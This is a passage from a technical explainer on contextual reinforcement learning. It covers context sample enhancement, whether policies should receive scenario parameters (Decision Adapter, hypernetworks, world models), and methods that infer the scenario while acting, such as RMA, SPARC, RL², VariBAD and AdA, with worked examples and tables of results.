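with all derivatives taken at $c_0$. The first correction to the reward is the direct effect of the context, such as a new target speed. The second arises because the system ends up in a slightly different state. Putting these values into the Bellman equation gives the **context-enhanced Bellman equation**:

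$$Q_{\text{CE}}(s,a,c) = \bar{r} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\bar{s}',c)}\left[Q_{\text{CE}}(\bar{s}',a',c)\right].$$

The program takes a recorded step, draws a random $\Delta c$, calculates $\bar{s}'$ and $\bar{r}$, and trains the agent as if the step had come from context $c_0 + \Delta c$. Chapman and colleagues call this **context sample enhancement**.

Take a cart of mass $m$ with velocity $v$, pushed with force $u$ for a time $\tau$. Its next velocity is $v' = v + u\tau/m$, and the reward is $-(v'-2)^2$, so the target velocity is 2. With $m = 1$, $v = 1$, $u = 2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the recorded step has $v' = 1.2$ and $r = -0.64$. The derivatives are

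$$\frac{\partial v'}{\partial m} = -\frac{u\tau}{m^2} = -0.2, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial v'} = -2(v'-2) = 1.6.$$

For a mass of 1.1, the calculated velocity is $1.2 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1.18$ and the calculated reward is $-0.64 + 1.6 \times (-0.02) = -0.672$. The true values are about 1.182 and −0.669. The approximation gets worse for heavier carts.

| Mass | Calculated next velocity | True next velocity | Error |
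|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.180 | 1.182 | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 1.160 | 1.167 | 0.007 |
| 2.0 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.100 |
| 2.5 | 0.900 | 1.080 | 0.180 |

At a mass of 2.5, the calculation wrongly predicts that a forward push slows the cart down.

### How far the approximation holds

Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the error in the Q-values grows at most with the square of the distance from $c_0$. They confirm this on a small grid where they can calculate both sets of Q-values exactly. For another result, they assume that the Q-values are off by at most $\delta$ for every suitably smooth policy, and that at least one such policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the real problem. Any such policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the approximate problem is then within $2\delta + 2\varepsilon$ of the best in the real one.

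The proof for the Q-values holds only if the policy doesn't react too strongly to the state. In the cart example with a discount factor of 0.99, the force could change by only about 0.01 for each unit of velocity. A useful controller usually has to react much more strongly, so the proof wouldn't cover it.

The experiments compared ordinary training in one context with two ways of adding variety: context sample enhancement with changes of size 0.1, and domain randomisation over the same distance, which used real simulations of the nearby contexts. The table shows the results for a pendulum with a target angle and a pole on a cart with a target position.

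| Task | Parameter changed in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Gravity or target | Both methods beat ordinary training |
| Pendulum | Length | All similar |
| Pendulum | Mass | Similar up to about 1.6, then ordinary training was best |
| Cart | Mass of the cart or pole | All similar |
| Cart | Gravity | Ordinary training was best |
| Cart | Pole length | Domain randomisation was best |
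| Cart | Distant target position | Context sample enhancement was best |

Context sample enhancement generally matched domain randomisation, even though it used data from only one context. But its advantage over ordinary training was clearer for new targets than for new physics. Errors in the calculated samples can't be the main reason for this difference, since domain randomisation with exact data often did no better. The changes of 0.1 used in training may have been too small to prepare a policy for much larger ones.

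Both methods also beat ordinary training in most tests on simulated running robots, but those tests varied only the target speed, direction or position. Their advantage was largest in a simple artificial task where the reward was always zero in the training context, so ordinary training had nothing to learn from.

The method fails when a small change in a parameter has a sudden effect. Suppose a walking robot lifts its foot 5 centimetres and trains with a kerb of 4.9 centimetres. Raising the kerb very slightly makes no difference, so the derivative is zero, and the calculated data show the foot clearing a kerb of 5.1 centimetres when the robot would actually trip. The method also fails for the crossed wires on the cart, because there are no intermediate wirings over which to take a derivative.

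The derivatives may also be unavailable. Chapman and colleagues obtained them for the pendulum and cart by differentiating the equations of motion, but many simulators don't provide them, and there is no meaningful derivative with respect to a Procgen seed. Estimating a derivative by changing the mass of a real robot and measuring the difference would require a second scenario, which the method is meant to avoid.

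An engineer who has the equations can often simulate other masses directly and use domain randomisation instead. Calculated samples would be more valuable if the recorded steps came from a real machine and only the derivatives came from a model. Chapman and colleagues suggest applying the method to fixed sets of recorded data, but they tested it only in simulation.

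## Telling the policy the parameters

Chapman and colleagues gave their agent the scenario parameters as inputs, but most policies trained with domain randomisation have to act without them. When an engineer knows the parameters, supplying them to the policy can help a great deal or do harm, depending on the task and on how the network uses the extra inputs.

### A control that may be reversed

Take a system with position $x$ and push $u$, in which the next position is

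$$x' = x + cu.$$

The parameter $c$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so in half the scenarios the control works backwards, as with the crossed wires on the cart. The aim is to bring $x$ from 1 to 0.

A policy that receives $c$ can reach 0 in one step by choosing $u = -cx$. Since $c^2 = 1$, the next position is $x - c^2x = 0$.

Suppose a policy doesn't receive $c$, has no memory and pushes in proportion to the position, $u = -kx$. The next position is then $(1 - ck)x$. When $c = 1$, $x$ shrinks only if $k is between 0 and 2, and when $c = -1$, only if $k$ is between −2 and 0. As in the similar example under domain randomisation, no value of $k$ shrinks $x$ in both cases.

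A policy with memory can try $u = -1$ and observe the next state. If the state is 0, the policy can stop. If it is 2, the control must be reversed, so the policy applies $u = +2$ and reaches 0 one step late.

Suppose the loss after each push is the distance from zero, added up over ten steps.

| Policy | Loss if $c = 1$ | Loss if $c = -1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
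| Has memory, tries −1 first | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No memory, $k = 0$ (never pushes) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No memory, $k = 0.5$ | 1 | 170 | 85.5 |

Knowing $c$ reduces the loss a lot for the proportional policies but only by 1 for the policy with memory. A smaller first push of −0.1 has the same average loss, since it lands on 0.9 or 1.1, and it avoids going to 2, which matters if 2 is off the end of the track.

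The restriction to proportional policies matters because a non-proportional policy can reach zero within two steps without receiving $c$ or remembering anything. One such policy pushes by $-x$ when the distance from zero is between 1 and 2, by $+x$ when it is between 2 and 4, by $-x$ when it is between 4 and 8, and so on, alternating. A push in the wrong direction doubles the distance, which puts the system in the next band, where the policy pushes the other way and reaches zero. This policy still can't match the informed one, because the two scenarios need opposite pushes at $x = 1$.

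### The optimality gap

Benjamins and colleagues measure what a policy loses by its **optimality gap**, which is its regret averaged over the scenarios:

$$\mathcal{OG}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[G(\pi^*_c, c) - G(\pi, c)\right],$$

where $\pi^*_c$ is the best policy for context $c$. In the example the best policy loses nothing, so the last column of the table is the optimality gap.

Their condition for one uninformed policy to be optimal in two scenarios comes from a construction that starts with the best policy for the first scenario and goes through the states one by one. If a state can occur in both scenarios and the first policy's action is also best in the second, the construction keeps that action. If a state can occur only in the second scenario, the first policy has no action for it, so the construction adds the second scenario's best action. If this works for every state, the resulting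 policy is optimal in both scenarios. It fails only at a **conflict state**, which can occur in both scenarios but needs a different action in each. A policy that receives the context can take the right action there in both scenarios, so an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only when policies receive the context.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap. Beukman and colleagues illustrate the range with an agent that has to enter a circle whose position depends on the context. If the possible circles overlap, an uninformed agent can head straight for the overlap and lose very little. If they are far apart, it has to visit them in turn and can do arbitrarily worse than an agent that knows which circle to enter.

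The gap between the generalist and the specialists was smaller on Pendulum than on the pole task. Neither comparison shows how much the gap would shrink if the generalist received the length. Measuring that requires training the same agent with and without the length as an input.

### Visible and hidden parameters in CARL

Benjamins and colleagues built a library called CARL (Context-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning) for such comparisons. It adds adjustable parameters to 20 existing environments, including balancing tasks, simulated walking robots, Super Mario levels and the design of RNA molecules. Of its 145 parameters, 99% affect the dynamics and only 4% affect the reward. The experimenter chooses which parameters the policy receives.

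Giving the policy the parameters helped most clearly with a two-legged walker in a medium of varying viscosity. Agents that received the viscosity learned faster and more steadily than agents that didn't, and reached a higher final score. In the test, the agent given every parameter, including those that never changed, failed more often than the agent given only the viscosity, which did well without a large drop in performance.

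In Super Mario, agents trained on 16 levels and were tested on 16 others. The context was the array of random numbers that a generator had used to build each level. Agents that received the context and agents that didn't performed almost equally well in training, but those that received it got further in the new levels.

Telling the agent the parameters did not always help. When the length of the pendulum varied, the average scores with visible and hidden length did not differ meaningfully over 20 training runs. Agents that received the length did better at some unseen lengths but far worse at others. When gravity and length varied together, the agent that wasn't told them did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel out. This is plausible, because gravity enters the pendulum's equation only as gravity divided by length, so doubling both leaves that term unchanged.

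### Why visible parameters can fail to help

If one way of acting suits every scenario, telling the policy the parameters gives the network more to learn without allowing a better policy.

The network also gets few examples of how the parameter matters. An agent may pass through hundreds of thousands of states in training, but the CARL experiments typically used 128 contexts. A network can fit 128 contexts closely without learning a rule that holds between or beyond them.

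Showing a policy the scenario parameters can also make training harder to set up. Benjamins and colleagues used an automatic method to tune settings such as the learning rate on three simple tasks. It found good settings more often and more reliably when the scenario parameters were hidden, though they could only speculate about why. A comparison may therefore be unfair to one kind of agent if it reuses settings tuned for the other.

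Finally, the usual way of supplying the parameters is crude. Most researchers append them to the state, as if the pole's length were another sensor reading. A typical unit in the first layer of the network then computes

$$\max(0,\ w \cdot s + v \cdot c + b),$$

where $s$ is the state and $w$, $v$ and $b$ are learned. The context stays fixed during an episode, so $v \cdot c$ only shifts the threshold at which the unit switches on. The weights $w$ on the state are the same in every scenario. Later layers can combine these shifted units into quite different behaviour, but they have to learn to do so indirectly.

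### Adapters and hypernetworks

Alternatively, the context can change the network's weights. A **hypernetwork** is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Beukman and colleagues used one in the **Decision Adapter**, which inserts a small network, the adapter, between two layers of an ordinary policy.

1. The policy turns the state into a list of features $x$.
2. The hypernetwork $H$ takes the context $c$ and produces the adapter's weights, $H(c)$.
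3. The adapter $A$ processes the features with those weights, and the program adds the result to the original features:

$$x \leftarrow x + A\big(x;\, H(c)\big).$$

4. The remaining layers turn the adjusted features into an action.

The hypernetwork can produce adapter weights for any context, whereas a separate adapter for each training scenario would be useless in a new one. Experience in one scenario also improves the weights the hypernetwork produces for others. The reinforcement-learning algorithm doesn't change.

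Beukman and colleagues compared the Decision Adapter with several other designs of about the same size. One appended the context to the state. Another, cGate, computed one list of features from the state and another from the context, then multiplied them entry by entry. A third, FLAP, used the context to set only the weights of the last layer.

The first test of the Decision Adapter used the toy equation with one coefficient, which is close to the reversed control. The position changes at a rate of $c$ times the action, and the agent has to hold it near zero. Since $c$ could be positive or negative, the uninformed policy generalised badly. The designs that received the context did reasonably well, and the Decision Adapter did best, including in extrapolation. With two coefficients, 16 training contexts and 441 test contexts, the Decision Adapter again did best, and appending the context came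 second. FLAP did poorly there, so changing weights isn't always better than adding inputs.

### Irrelevant parameters

An engineer may not know which parameters matter and may supply some that don't. To simulate this, Beukman and colleagues varied the length of the pole on the cart and added useless inputs to the context. These inputs were always 1 in training and 0 in testing.

With no useless inputs, the Decision Adapter, cGate and the appended context all scored near the maximum, and adding one made little difference. As more were added, the scores of cGate and the appended context dropped sharply, while the Decision Adapter's stayed fairly stable. With 100 useless inputs, the Decision Adapter still did much better than the appended context did with 20. Results were similar on a simulated four-legged robot, trained with body masses of 5, 35 and 75 and tested with masses from 0.5 to 100.

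The formula for a first-layer unit suggests why appended inputs are so fragile. An input that is always 1 acts like part of the constant $b$, so training need not drive its weight to zero. When 100 such inputs change to 0 together, the unit loses the sum of their weights. If these have random signs and similar sizes, the sum is typically about ten times the size of a single weight. In the Decision Adapter, the same change disturbs only the adapter's correction, and the original features still reach the next layer. This may explain its stability, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

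This test is severe because the network cannot learn that an input is irrelevant if it never varies in training. An engineer who noticed that an input was constant could remove it. But the Decision Adapter was also more robust on the pole task when the useless inputs varied a little around 1 in training and around 0 in the test.

The Decision Adapter did worse as the context became noisier, although no worse than the appended context. It overfitted when trained on too narrow a range. The design normally scales each parameter by its largest value in training, and it tolerated a scale that was wrong by a factor of two or three, but not by several orders of magnitude. It also took longer to train than the other designs.

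### World models that receive the context

Some agents learn a simulator of their environment, called a **world model**, and train in it. Dreamer, a well-known algorithm of this type, compresses observations into an internal state, learns to predict how that state changes with each action, and trains its policy on simulated episodes.

Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, compared two ways of giving Dreamer the context. The simple way appends it to each observation. But imagined episodes contain no new observations, so the model has to carry the pole's length along in its internal state, and the policy loses the information if the model fails to do so. Their alternative supplies the context directly to the part that predicts the next internal state,

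$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c),$$

where $h$ and $z$ are the predictable and random parts of the internal state and $a$ is the action. The parts that predict observations and rewards also receive $c$, as do the policy and its value function.

The experiments used the pole on a cart and the two-legged walker from CARL, with 100 training contexts. The table shows some of the scores for contexts outside the trained range, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches a specialist.

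| Task and parameters varied | One training scenario | Context hidden | Context appended | Context throughout the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, from images: length | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Walker, from numbers: motor strength | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Walker, from numbers: gravity and motor strength | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Walker, from images: gravity and motor strength | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

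Inside the trained range, all three methods that trained on varied scenarios scored above 0.92 on these tasks, so the choice between them hardly mattered. Outside that range, supplying the context throughout the model gave the best results overall, although hiding the context worked best on the task in the third row. The largest improvement was on the pole task, but the agent still scored far below a specialist there.

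Prasanna and colleagues also examined the images that the models produced when they encoded a picture of one pole and then changed the length supplied to the model. The model that received the context throughout redrew the pole to fit the new length more faithfully than the model with appended context. When the supplied length exceeded any in training, the first model tried to extend the longest pole from training, while the second drew that pole unchanged. This suggests that the first model had learned, at least roughly, what the supplied length meant, rather than reading the length off the picture. The examples are few, and a better picture doesn't guarantee a better policy.

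### Why changing weights suits a reversed control

The ideal policy for the reversed control, $u = -cx$, multiplies the context by the state. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* builds its method, DMA*-SH, around such products. DMA*-SH estimates the context from recent steps instead of receiving it, but how it uses that estimate is relevant here.

A network of the usual $\max(0, \cdot)$ units, with $x$ and $c$ as inputs, divides the range of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. The product $cx$ isn't linear in any region where both can vary, so no finite network of this kind can equal it exactly. A hypernetwork can. Split the position into $p = \max(0, x)$ and $q = \max(0, -x)$, so that $x = p - q$. Let the hypernetwork output the two weights $c - 1$ and $-(c + 1)$. The adapter multiplies $p$ and $q$ by these weights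 and adds the results to the originals:

$$p + (c-1)p = cp, \qquad q - (c+1)q = -cq.$$

The sum is $c(p - q) = cx$, and reversing its sign gives the ideal push.

This advantage is narrower than it may seem. If $c$ is exactly 1 or −1 and $x$ stays between −1 and 1, then

$$cx = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x + c| - |x - c|\big),$$

which an ordinary network can compute with four units, since each absolute value needs two. So an added input can represent a perfect sign flip within a limited range. Outside that range the formula breaks down. At $x = 3$ and $c = 1$ it gives 1 instead of 3, so the policy would push too weakly. The paper also argues that networks with an added input are more sensitive to noise, because a small error in the estimated context can carry it across the boundary between two opposite behaviours.

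DMA*-SH uses one hypernetwork to adjust three networks: a model that predicts the next change of state, the policy, and the network that estimates Q-values. The hypernetwork learns only from that model's prediction errors. In the example, the predicted change is $cu$ and the best push is $-cx$. Both contain the factor $c$, so what the hypernetwork learns from prediction should also help with control.

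*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* tests this on tasks with reversed or swapped controls and on tasks with ordinary changes such as gravity. For each task, it uses 20 training contexts and ten runs per method. The table gives its normalised scores, averaged over training and test contexts. The first column of scores is for tasks where scenarios need conflicting actions, and the second is for tasks where one policy can do well in all scenarios.

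| Method | Context | Conflicting actions | One policy can do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Hidden | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Added input | True values | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Decision Adapter | True values | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| DMA* (added input) | Estimated | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| DMA*-SH (changed weights) | Estimated | 0.80 | 0.76 |

When no single policy can do well in every scenario, giving the network the context matters far more than how the network uses it. Adding the context as an input raised the score from 0.41 to 0.74, and the Decision Adapter raised it by only another 0.03. When one policy can do well in every scenario, adding the true parameter values to the input made no difference on average.

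DMA*-SH beat the version that receives the same kind of estimate as an added input by 0.05 on the conflicting tasks and by 0.03 on the others. These numbers support changing the weights in general, but are only weak evidence that doing so suits sign flips in particular. The advantage also varied between tasks. The score rose from 679 to 840 on a robot arm that had to reach small targets with its controls swapped, but only from 75 to 76 on a simple cart-like system with a reversible control.

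Because of its extra components, DMA*-SH trained 79% more slowly than a simpler method that adds the estimate to the input. According to the paper, it may also be less effective when the context changes the rewards, because its hypernetwork learns only from the dynamics.

### Parameters that change or come from the agent

All these methods treat the context as a short list of numbers that stays fixed. In *Contextual Intelligence*, Biedenkapp argues that this is too narrow and distinguishes two kinds of context. **Allogenic** context comes from the environment and is outside the agent's influence, such as gravity, the weight of a load or the position of walls. **Autogenic** context comes from the agent's own behaviour or internal condition, such as its battery level, the wear on its motors or the subtask it has chosen.

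The two also tend to change differently. When a delivery robot leaves a paved path to let somebody pass, the friction changes suddenly, then stays roughly constant until the robot returns. Its battery drains gradually, and the robot can slow the drain by moving more efficiently. Biedenkapp proposes separate parts of the network for information that changes at different speeds, so that slow and fast signals don't mask each other.

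This disagreement is partly about definitions. In a contextual MDP the context is by definition fixed within an episode, so a draining battery belongs to the state, as the drone's remaining flying time did. But assuming a fixed context also affects the network's design. Beukman and colleagues point out that a program could save time by computing the adapter's weights once per episode and reusing them. If friction changes partway through the episode, the program has to detect the change and recompute the weights.

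Biedenkapp would also include non-physical context, such as an agent's role in a team or a country's traffic laws. A self-driving car leaving Germany may have to obey a new speed limit even though the road surface is the same. Whether something counts as allogenic can depend on the point of view. Other vehicles are part of the environment if they follow a fixed plan, but they are partly under the car's influence if they react to it. The paper is a research proposal without experiments, so it doesn't show whether separating the two kinds of context would improve generalisation.

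## Working out the scenario while acting

An engineer can give the policy a pole's length or a load's mass only if somebody has measured it. Otherwise, the policy has to adapt within the episode by inferring the scenario from how the system responds to its actions.

A force $u$ applied for a time $\tau$ raises a cart's velocity by $u\tau/m$, so a single push can reveal the mass $m$. If a force of 2 applied for 0.1 seconds raises the velocity by 0.2, the mass is 1, and if it raises the velocity by only 0.1, the mass is 2. A network that receives the force and the velocities before and after the push has enough information to push a heavier cart harder without changing its weights.

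Researchers use two methods to let a policy work out the scenario while it acts. One is to train a separate estimator to output the parameters, or a summary of them, which usually requires the true parameter values during training. The other is to give the policy a memory and train the whole network on reward alone, without specifying what the memory should store.

### A policy with a separate estimator

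Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, trained two networks in simulation. They used reinforcement learning to train a "universal policy" $\pi(s, c)$, which takes the state $s$ and the true parameters $c$ as inputs. They used supervised learning to train an estimator $\phi$ to predict $c$ from the current state and the last three states and actions. In use, the estimate replaces the true value, so the action is $\pi(s, \phi(\text{recent history}))$. They call this estimation **online system identification**.

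Their first version performed much worse than the same policy with the true parameters. The estimator had been trained only on data from a policy that was given the true parameters, so as soon as it made an error, the policy moved in ways those data did not cover, which led to further errors. They ran the policy on the estimator's output, recorded the movements together with the true parameters, and retrained the estimator on the old and new data. After three to five rounds of this, the policy performed almost as well with the estimator as with the true parameters.

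The four test tasks were to balance a double pendulum with an unknown centre of mass, throw a block of unknown mass to a set height, hop over ground of unknown friction, and swing up a pole of unknown length with an unknown weight at its tip. In one test, the hopping robot crossed a 10-metre stretch with different friction from the rest of the track. The estimator detected the change, although friction had never changed within a training episode. The same policy did worse when its friction input stayed fixed at the original value.

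Unexpectedly, on poles longer and heavier than any in training, the policy did much better with the estimator than with the true parameters. Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimator may have learned to switch between familiar behaviours over time. The estimator may also have helped because it had learned to output values inside the trained range, whereas the policy had never received true values outside that range. Yu and colleagues tested neither explanation, and all the experiments were in simulation.

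### Rapid motor adaptation on a walking robot

An estimator doesn't have to recover the parameters themselves. Suppose the cart's motor also has an unknown strength $k$, so that a push raises the velocity by $ku\tau/m$. Doubling both $k$ and $m$ leaves every movement unchanged, so no estimator could tell the original values from the doubled ones. This doesn't affect the choice of push, which depends only on the ratio $k/m$.

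Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) cite this kind of ambiguity as one reason for estimating a compressed code in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation). Their robot, the A1, has four legs and weighs about 12 kilograms. Training took place entirely in simulation, in two phases.

1. An encoder compresses 17 numbers describing the scenario into a code $z$ of 8 numbers. The 17 are the load's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. A base policy receives $z$, the robot's state and its previous action, and outputs target positions for the joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so $z$ comes to contain whatever helps the robot walk.
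2. The policy and encoder then stay fixed. A new network, the adaptation module, receives the last 50 states and actions, about half a second of movement, and outputs an estimate $\hat z$. Supervised learning minimises $\|\hat z - z\|^2$.

The encoder acts as a teacher with access to the parameters, and the adaptation module is a student that learns to produce the same code from movement alone. As in the 2017 work, the student's own estimates control the robot while it collects training data. The first phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps and about a day on a desktop computer, and the second took 80 million steps and three hours. On the real robot, the policy acts 100 times per second and the module updates its estimate 10 times per second.

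Kumar and colleagues compared six policies in simulation, over parameter ranges slightly wider than those in training.

| Policy | Success rate | Distance walked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| True code $z$ | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Estimated code (RMA) | 73.5% | 1.34 |
| Domain randomisation, no code | 62.4% | 1.13 |
| Estimated values of the 17 parameters | 56.5% | 1.17 |
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1% | 1.15 |
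| Code adjusted from trial runs in the new scenario | 41.7% | 0.95 |

RMA performed only slightly worse than a policy given the true code. Estimating all 17 parameters produced a lower success rate than ignoring them, which supports compressing them. The method in the last row was at a disadvantage because the parameters changed at random during the episode, about once every 100 steps, and a method that learns slowly from trial runs can't adapt that quickly.

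The real robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials on outdoor stairs, which had never appeared in training, and in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. It carried up to 12 kilograms, twice the heaviest load in training. With plastic over its feet, it succeeded in 90% of runs on a plastic sheet covered in oil. When it began to slip, two of the eight numbers in its code changed, and stayed changed after it recovered its stride.

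With the module switched off, the robot did much worse indoors and stopped moving forward under heavy loads. This shows that the policy relied on the module, but not that estimation beats domain randomisation on a real robot, because Kumar and colleagues left the domain-randomised policy out of the physical tests to avoid damaging the robot. The policy with its module off is a poor substitute, as the table shows, because it was trained to expect a code and a domain-randomised policy is trained without one. Most indoor tests also had only five trials.

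### Training in one phase

Many earlier methods that infer the scenario from recent experience also train in two phases, but their encoder learns to predict the next state. In *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) argue that this is the wrong target for zero-shot generalisation. A full description of the dynamics can help an agent that will keep learning, since it may later try quite different behaviour, but a fixed policy has "only one chance to get it right" and needs only the information relevant to its own behaviour. They therefore trained the encoder together with the policy, using the policy's learning signal.

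On a pendulum of varying length, the total return over training was −78,892 with joint training, −108,771 with an encoder trained on prediction and −80,745 with the true length as an input. On the cart, the methods were within about 1% of each other. When a car with varying engine power had to climb a hill, joint training did five times as well as the prediction-trained encoder but less than half as well as using the true engine power as an input. These figures come from the training scenarios, so they measure learning rather than generalisation. The paper also reports better results than earlier methods in unseen scenarios.

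Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) combined joint training with RMA's teacher and student in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (AAAI 2026). Their method, SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control), repeats four steps.

1. The student policy acts, using the current observation and the last 50 observations and actions.
2. Reinforcement learning updates an expert policy, which also receives the true parameters.
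3. Supervised learning moves the student's code towards the expert's current code.
4. The program copies the expert's remaining layers into the student.

The student's target keeps changing because the expert is still learning, but nobody has to choose which version of the expert to freeze, and training can continue indefinitely.

The main test used Gran Turismo 7, a detailed racing simulator with about 500 cars. Grooten and colleagues ranked the cars by how unusual they were in mass, size, power and similar features. They trained on the most ordinary 80% and held out the rest, about 100 cars that included a racing kart and a heavy pickup truck. Each method trained one policy per track for all the cars, with three runs. The table gives the percentage of unseen cars that completed a lap, with the average lap time relative to the game's built-in driver in brackets. Lower times are better, and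 an unfinished lap counts as 2.

| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2 (1.06) | 81.9 (1.17) | 100 (0.96) |
| Recent history as input | 92.6 (1.08) | 86.7 (1.12) | 99.3 (0.96) |
| RMA | 97.1 (1.06) | 78.0 (1.30) | 100 (0.97) |
| SPARC | 98.1 (1.05) | 89.0 (1.12) | 100 (0.96) |
| True car parameters, no history | 90.9 (1.13) | 89.6 (1.12) | 85.3 (1.14) |

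SPARC completed the most laps overall, but some of its leads were small. On Grand Valley, it completed laps with about one more car than RMA did. Its lead over RMA was largest on the 25-kilometre Nürburgring, but RMA also did worse there on the training cars (88.0% against SPARC's 95.9%), so part of the gap reflects how well each method learned to drive those cars rather than how well it generalised. The policy given only the current observation was slightly faster than SPARC at Catalunya.

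The policy given the true parameters finished nearly every lap in the training cars, but in unseen cars it did worst on two tracks. As with the long, heavy poles, correct values can mislead a policy when they lie outside the range it was trained on. However, this policy received no history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the parameters.

A game update in March 2025 provided a stronger test by changing the simulated physics. Grooten and colleagues ran their existing policies in the new version without retraining them. On Grand Valley, the share of unseen cars that completed a lap fell from 98% to 97% for SPARC, from 95% to 82% for RMA and from 94% to 73% for the policy with history as a plain input. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers of cars out of 103, so each probably comes from a single training run. Even so, the gap between SPARC and the others is large,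 and the researchers did not control what the update changed.

### RL² and learning what to remember

Unlike the teacher in RMA or SPARC, memory-based meta-learning does not need the true parameters during training. It also keeps the weights fixed in each new scenario, whereas other meta-learning methods update them. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the first memory-based methods for deep reinforcement learning. The name refers to a slow reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a network to act like a fast one.

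1. Draw a scenario and clear the recurrent network's memory.
2. At each step, give the network the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed and a flag that shows whether an episode has just ended. The network updates its memory and chooses an action.
3. When an episode ends, restart the environment in the same scenario but keep the memory.
4. After a fixed number of episodes, draw a new scenario and clear the memory again.
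5. Update the weights with an ordinary algorithm to raise the total reward over all the episodes in a scenario.

The reward has to be an input because two scenarios may differ only in what they reward. The last step makes exploration worthwhile. Suppose each episode allows one pull of a lever. Lever A always pays 0.6. Lever B pays 1 every time in half of the scenarios and nothing in the other half. For a single episode, A is better, because B averages 0.5. Over two episodes, trying B first and then using the better lever earns

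$$0.5 + \left(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6\right) = 1.3,$$

compared with 1.2 from pulling A twice. Over ten episodes the totals are 7.7 and 6. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, makes the same point: the need to explore is implicit in the objective, so the designer doesn't have to add a separate reward for it. Within one long episode, the same reasoning applies to early and late steps.

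Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on sets of levers with random chances of paying out. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, it collected 83.5 on average, about the same as the 82.8 from the Gittins index, a method mathematicians designed for this problem. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9 and the Gittins index collected 463.7.

They then trained the agent to find a target in small mazes from camera images, with two episodes per maze. In 1,000 new mazes, the average successful route fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second. In larger mazes than any in training, it fell from 180 to 152. Three further episodes brought no more improvement. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These results come from the best of several training runs, which varied greatly in performance.

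### VariBAD's belief over scenarios

In RL², training alone determines what the memory holds. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) trains the memory to represent a belief about the scenario, much like the posterior over worlds in the epistemic POMDP. The prior comes from the training scenarios.

In a simple example, an agent searches a grid for a goal that is equally likely to be in any of 20 cells. After the agent visits one of them and finds nothing, the probability for each remaining cell rises from 1/20 to 1/19. The best policy searches the remaining cells systematically. With posterior sampling, a common shortcut, the agent picks one possible goal at random, walks straight there and then picks another, so it often crosses the same cells again.

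Listing every possible scenario is impractical in larger problems. VariBAD therefore describes a scenario by a short list of numbers $m$. A recurrent encoder turns the experience so far, $h_t$, into a probability distribution $q(m \mid h_t)$, given by a mean and a spread for each number. A decoder learns to predict states and rewards from $m$. For a full sequence of experience $h_T$, training maximises

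$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim q(m \mid h_t)}\left[\log p(h_T \mid m)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(m \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m \mid h_{t-1})\big).$$

The first term favours beliefs that let the decoder predict the whole sequence, including steps after $t$. The second penalises large changes in the belief from one step to the next. The policy receives the belief's mean and spread as well as the state, so it can act differently when the belief is uncertain. The decoder isn't needed after training.

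On a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD's behaviour closely matched the best possible search. By the third episode it did as well as a policy that was told where the goal was, while posterior sampling needed six episodes. On simulated running robots, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. Of the two, VariBAD learned faster and more steadily, and it scored higher on one of the tasks. Two of the four tasks were narrow tests, though, because the robot only had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards.

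VariBAD usually didn't need the policy's learning signal to train its encoder, and leaving it out made training much faster. Ndir and colleagues, by contrast, argue for training the encoder and policy jointly. Both could be right for their own tasks. If nearly everything that varies also affects the best action, predicting the dynamics already gives the policy what it needs. Joint training should matter more when much of the variation is irrelevant.

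### AdA and 25 billion tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, applied the RL² recipe at a far larger scale. The agent, AdA, acts in a three-dimensional world, which it sees through a simulated camera. A task combines a layout, a goal and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn into a purple cube. Some of the rules can be hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

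The training pool had 25 billion tasks, built from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. AdA had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory between attempts. Its memory was a transformer, a network that uses attention to look back over earlier steps. Prioritised level replay chose the training tasks. A smaller agent trained beforehand guided the first 4 billion of about 100 billion steps.

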